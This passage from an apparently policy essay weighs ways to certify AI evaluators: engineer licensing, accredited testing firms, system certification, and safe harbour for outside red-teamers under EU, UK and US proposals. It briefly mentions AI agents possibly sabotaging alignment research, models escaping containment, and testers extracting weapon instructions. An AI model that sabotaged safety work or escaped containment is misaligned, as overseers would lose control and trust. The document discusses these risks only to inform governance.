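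Even this exam might not last, because Chen and colleagues used Claude to find the cheating. An issuer would have to keep testing its questions on the latest models and drop any question where a person adds nothing to the model's answer. Besides testing skill, a certification could give holders a reason to check the work properly, because the issuer can strike off anyone who signs a false safety report.

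### Where the comparison with security breaks down

Thousands of hospitals, retailers and councils hire security staff whose skills they cannot judge. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they employ researchers who can assess an applicant's code and papers. They would learn little from a credential that they could not learn from a work test. Product testing is again the exception, because any company with a chatbot may need a tester.

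AI systems are also more secret than the software that hackers made their names attacking in the 1990s. Anyone could buy that software, so strangers could repeat the attacks. SecureBio's most important finding concerned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that the public never had. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data, but this makes its results harder to check. Evaluators whose best work stays confidential have less to show an employer. That is an argument for credentials, but an exam couldn't use the systems they would work on, because those are secret too.

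Security has no single measure of success either, as the penetration test on the university network showed, but a client can at least confirm that a tester got into a server. If an evaluator concludes that a model cannot help an amateur make a weapon, years without an attack would not prove the evaluator right, because perhaps nobody tried. If the evaluator is wrong, everyone who checks the work could make the same mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research.

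The largest difference is how much people can learn from failure. Economists could show that licensing midwives saved lives because there were many deaths to count. Suppose the AI industry has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and certifying its engineers would halve that chance. Without certification, the average wait for a first catastrophe would be a century, and one event would not show whether certification worked. Smaller failures happen often enough to study, but nobody knows how well their lessons apply to large ones.

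### The case for starting early

If waiting to learn from a catastrophe is too dangerous, people need good habits before the first one. Sinha and colleagues make a related point about design. The internet still depends on an insecure system for routing traffic because that system is too entrenched to replace, but builders of AI systems are not yet locked in and could agree on safer practices now.

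Waiting for settled knowledge could also take a very long time. According to the National Academies, software developers had debated professionalisation for several decades without reaching a consensus. Meanwhile, other organisations will offer credentials. Employers who cannot tell AI security from other kinds of safety work may treat ISC2's planned exam as proof of competence in all of them.

A standard set early can preserve early mistakes. If issuers had fixed a syllabus when red-teaming mostly meant typing clever requests into a chatbot, it would be little use to someone testing an agent that can run programs. It therefore makes sense to start with measures that are easy to reverse. Evaluators could agree on what every report must disclose, including how many attempts they made, which version they tested and who paid. Developers and testers could agree on how long to keep quiet about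 a flaw that nobody can fix. If these rules turn out to be wrong, they can rewrite them in a few months. A compulsory exam for alignment researchers would be much harder to withdraw, because everyone who had paid for it and passed would have a reason to keep it.

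## Should people, firms or AI systems be certified?

An exam is one way to hold AI developers and their testers to a standard. A government could also approve testing companies or the AI systems themselves, or it could protect outsiders who look for faults and judge them by what they find. Information security has precedents for each of these approaches, and by late 2026 European and American officials were working out which to use for AI.

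### A licence to build AI

In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023), a law professor, proposes making it illegal to build AI without a licence. Engineers would need an approved education and would have to follow a code of conduct and practice guidelines written by independent engineers. Those who broke the rules could be fined, lose their licence or be sued for malpractice. Information security has few precedents for this. The closest is Ghana's compulsory accreditation, since the US Defense Department's rule covers only its own staff and contractors.

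The argument has six steps:

1. Judging how to build an AI system well takes expertise that legislators and courts lack.
2. Methods change faster than governments can rewrite regulations, but working engineers can keep up.
3. Many of the people AI harms are not the developer's customers, so they cannot bargain for more care.
4. Safety has to go in from the start, because people can often get around safeguards added later, and lawsuits come after the harm.
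5. Engineers have the most control over how AI is built, but their employers reward speed.
6. A licence would give engineers duties that an employer cannot override, so they could refuse unsafe work.

The last step matters most. Suppose a manager wants to release a model on Friday, but a safety test needs two more weeks. Today the manager can overrule or fire an engineer who objects, and have a colleague release the model. If every engineer would lose their licence for skipping the test, the manager would have nobody to replace the objector with. Sharma compares this to a hospital, which cannot cut its budget so far that its doctors would have to commit malpractice.

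A professional duty protects an engineer from a manager's pressure only if the rule names the required test. A duty to "take care" would leave the two arguing about what care requires. This protection also fails if the company can move the work abroad or give it to AI agents, which do not hold licences. Professional duties also do not always withstand pressure from whoever is paying. Sharma cites Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a case where bad accounting hurt the public, though accounting was already a licensed profession. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting. When an Andersen partner, Carl Bass, objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

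Most American states exempt engineers from this system if they design products for the manufacturer that employs them, so Sharma overstates how widely it is used in saying that every other form of engineering uses it. Engineers at AI companies are in much the same position as the exempt engineers.

The main objection to licensing AI engineers is that their field has no settled standards to enforce. Sharma replies that professions begin with crude minimum rules against the worst practices and refine them over time. An early rule might require engineers to check training data for privacy violations. That is reasonable, but a legislature could impose crude rules on companies directly, without deciding who may work for them.

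Malpractice law could lower the standard engineers have to meet. Sharma wants courts to compare engineers with the customary practice of their profession, partly to protect them from blame for bad luck. In ordinary negligence cases, an American court can decide that a whole industry's custom is too lax, as one did in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios. If custom were the test and no AI company ran a particular check, skipping that check would not be malpractice.

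A milder version would require companies to name a qualified person responsible for AI, and let everyone else work without a qualification. IAPP points to European privacy law, which made many organisations designate someone to oversee compliance. Demand for privacy staff grew so fast that organisations were still catching up long after the law took effect. IAPP concludes that training should start before the rules take effect. It sells the AIGP certification, so it would profit from an early start. Growth in demand also does not show that privacy improved.

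### Approving the firms that test

CREST accredits security testing companies as well as examining individual testers. Approving firms makes sense because clients hire firms, and because a firm can have things no individual has, such as secure premises, written procedures and a team that includes both a chemist and a hacker. A firm also has a reputation to lose. But CREST's exam leak showed that a body run by its members may find it awkward to discipline one of them.

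The payment-card industry uses the same model on a larger scale. In 2006 the main card companies set up a council to manage a common security standard. The council approves firms to act as assessors. Shops and payment processors that handle many cards generally have one of these firms inspect them every year. The inspected company usually chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient rival.

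Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, passed its assessment in April 2008. According to prosecutors, hackers had broken into its corporate network in December 2007. They went on to steal about 130 million card numbers, and Heartland did not announce the breach until January 2009. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, said the assessments had no value, though he had an incentive to blame the assessors.

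Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors and said that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, because a company can pass an assessment in April and neglect its systems by June. But if investigators can always find a lapse afterwards, no breach is ever treated as evidence against the standard, and nobody learns whether the assessments work.

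Changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central pool, and checked by other inspectors who repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI regulator could copy all three changes. The repeat checks would be harder, because an inspector can measure smoke again with the same instrument, while a second AI evaluator may reasonably use a different method.

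### Certifying the system itself

A product can be certified without judging the competence of the people who built it. The precedent is Common Criteria, an international scheme that grew out of American, Canadian and European ones in the 1990s. The vendor first documents which threats its product resists and under what conditions. The vendor then pays a licensed laboratory to test those claims. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which other member countries recognise at least at the lower levels. The levels run from 1 to 7 and show how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product, not how secure it is.

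Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002. The evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, and it covered only casual or accidental attempts to breach security. Less than a year later, the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 and Windows XP machines. The certificate was accurate about what the laboratory had tested, but many buyers faced attackers it did not cover. A certificate for a chatbot could mislead in the same way if the laboratory assumed that users would ask honest questions.

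AI developers also change their systems often, but a certificate applies to only one version in one configuration. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much the configuration matters. If a developer needed a new certificate for every update, it might delay a repair to avoid paying for the certificate.

One answer is to repeat the full assessment only after a significant change. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models, lets a developer skip some steps if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model must either predate the code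 or have gone through the full assessment itself, so a developer cannot build a long chain of exemptions, each based on the last.

This is still not certification, because the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports its reasons to the EU's AI Office. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's procedures and does not prove that a model is safe. EU law has something close to product certification for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring. Their makers will have to show that the systems meet legal requirements, in some cases to an outside body. But the EU has postponed the rules for some of these systems until December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

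### Protecting people who test from outside

Bug bounties showed that companies can pay strangers for useful findings without asking for their qualifications. This approach is attractive for AI because outsiders do not depend on the developer for a salary, and others can often check their findings. A tester who gets a model to reveal how to build a weapon, and records how they did it, has shown some competence whatever their education.

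Testers also need safe harbour, a promise that nobody will punish them if they follow certain rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing testers or closing their accounts. It also concerns security flaws, so testing whether a model gives biased or dangerous advice might not count.

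The EU code goes further for companies that sign it. Once a model is on the market, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version. They must also provide a version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Models that are similarly safe to a reference model are exempt. A company may choose the evaluators, but must publish the criteria it uses. It may not retaliate legally or technically over tests or published findings as long as the evaluators:

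- do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- do not deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully
- do not deliberately endanger public safety
- do not use their findings as threats
- follow the company's published disclosure procedure

This should protect testers from lawsuits over terms of service. However, free access doesn't pay them for their work, and the code mentions bug bounties only as an example of what a company might offer, so a tester without a grant or an employer may not be able to afford the time.

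The old objection to full disclosure, that a published attack can help criminals, applies here too. Under the code, a company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. It can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. This exception makes sense for instructions that help people make weapons. But it is unclear under the code who decides whether a case is exceptional, and a company could use the exception to hide an embarrassing result.

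A harder problem is that outsiders choose what to test. Dozens of them may try to trick a chatbot into swearing while nobody spends a month checking whether it can help with a pathogen. If the outsiders report nothing, a regulator cannot tell whether the model is safe, the testers lacked skill or they all tested for something else, so someone still has to carry out a planned set of tests before release.

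### Europe's rules for evaluators

The code covers those tests too. A signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. It can skip this if the model is a similarly safe one, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. A company that finds no evaluator must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The *Position Statement* from interface had recommended exempting companies only if a four-week search failed.

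For evaluation teams in general, the code suggests someone who has a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience, someone who has developed a published test that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or someone who has three years of relevant work experience. External evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they assess, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security. Neither list includes an exam. The criteria resemble how AI companies already hire, and they favour people who have had the chance to build a track record.

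The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations, not as a minimum. SecureBio had 15 weekdays between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivery of its final report. An evaluator with tests ready to run needs less time than one who has to design them, but 15 days still leaves little room to investigate a surprising result.

Signatories may not store or analyse a model's inputs or outputs from external evaluations without the evaluator's permission. This helps keep test questions out of the next model's training data. Evaluators also control the publication of their findings. But the developer still picks the evaluator and only has to explain its choice to the AI Office.

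The European Commission's AI Office is working on a way to score external evaluators on qualifications and independence. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". A strict reading could exclude any evaluator the developer pays. The experts suggested criteria for scoring financial independence, and the office may still change its views.

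Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Just before that date, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, according to the text of the law reproduced by Better Regulation. These experts have less reason to please the developer than evaluators the developer hires.

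### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

In September 2025 the British government set out a gradual approach in a roadmap for AI assurance, the work of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. It planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an account of the information that assessors need from developers. This work would prepare for a possible scheme to certify or register people. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

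Starting with a voluntary code and a list of skills is sensible while methods are unsettled. It also avoids creating titles before anyone knows whether buyers want them, a problem the UK Cyber Security Council has had. But a voluntary code cannot make a developer open its systems to an assessor. Unless buyers or regulators insist on that access, developers may favor the assessors who ask for the least.

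### Two American bills

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It is not yet law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside check. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor would have to be competent but would not need a licence. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework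 and safeguards are good enough.

Under the bill, the licence would belong to the verifying organisation. An applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's technical qualifications and how it would keep up with new models. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. The under secretary would also have to revoke it if an approved model turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness. The bill defines a model as safe enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could disagree about that without either making a technical mistake.

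Verifiers would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that Congress's auditors would report each year on the market for verifiers and on the verifiers' independence from the industry. OpenAI has endorsed the plan for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A critic's post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the office responsible for all this is created by a single line in the bill's definitions. The office would have 180 days to write the licensing rules.

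Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act sets the same deadline for its verifiers, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model by order, while under Anthropic's draft the department would first have to persuade a federal court.

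In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Even if evaluators' fees can't depend on the result, a developer can have a strong incentive to choose a lax evaluator. Suppose two evaluators charge the same fee, and a finding from either would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million. If the strict evaluator reports a problem with 30% of models and the lax one with 10%, the developer can expect to lose $15 million with the first and $5 million with the second. The $10 million difference could easily exceed the evaluator's whole fee.

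Registration without a licence has some merit. The field is young, its methods are disputed, and a university group with a new test could start work without waiting for an official to approve its plan. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' own security and on models that escape containment. But a regulator could let newcomers in and still remove evaluators who did poor work. The department would need standards to do that, and the draft does not give it the power to set them.

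Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording in the company's draft bill that overrides state AI laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino made no such promise about licensing evaluators, but suggested that later proposals would address some other criticisms. Cimino also said the draft left out some of what the company wants in law, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz replied that circulating a weak bill shows lawmakers what the company would accept.

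### Comparing the four

| Option | Competence | Independence | Access to systems | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License engineers | Hard to test while standards are unsettled | Weak, because the employer pays | Full, from inside | Slow, because existing holders may resist |
| Accredit testing firms | Covers the team and its methods | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Good if the law requires it | Moderate, through changes to a firm's plan |
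| Certify systems | Judges the product instead of its makers | Depends on who pays the laboratory | Full, for the version tested | Slow, because each major change needs a new test |
| Protect outside testers | Visible in the findings | Strong | Mostly limited to released models | Fast, because testers can change methods at will |

The people with the most access to an AI system tend to depend most on its developer. Engineers who can inspect everything work for the company. Outsiders are free to publish what they like, but they may see a model only after its release. An accredited firm could have both access and independence, but only if the law required the developer to give it access and the developer did not choose the firm.

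Accredited firms are the best choice for testing the most capable models before release, with protected outsiders looking for what the firms missed. Licensing individual engineers would add little, because a firm's accreditation can already depend on its staff's qualifications, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. A regulator can also revise that requirement without taking away anyone's right to work.

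Even under a well-designed scheme, verifiers would have few clients. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor could lose one without losing much income. Only a handful of developers are likely to pass the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion threshold, and a verifier might get half its income from one of them. Assigning verifiers at random would not solve this if the developers still paid them. The government could instead charge all the developers a levy and pay the verifiers itself, so that no verifier's income depended on pleasing any one developer.
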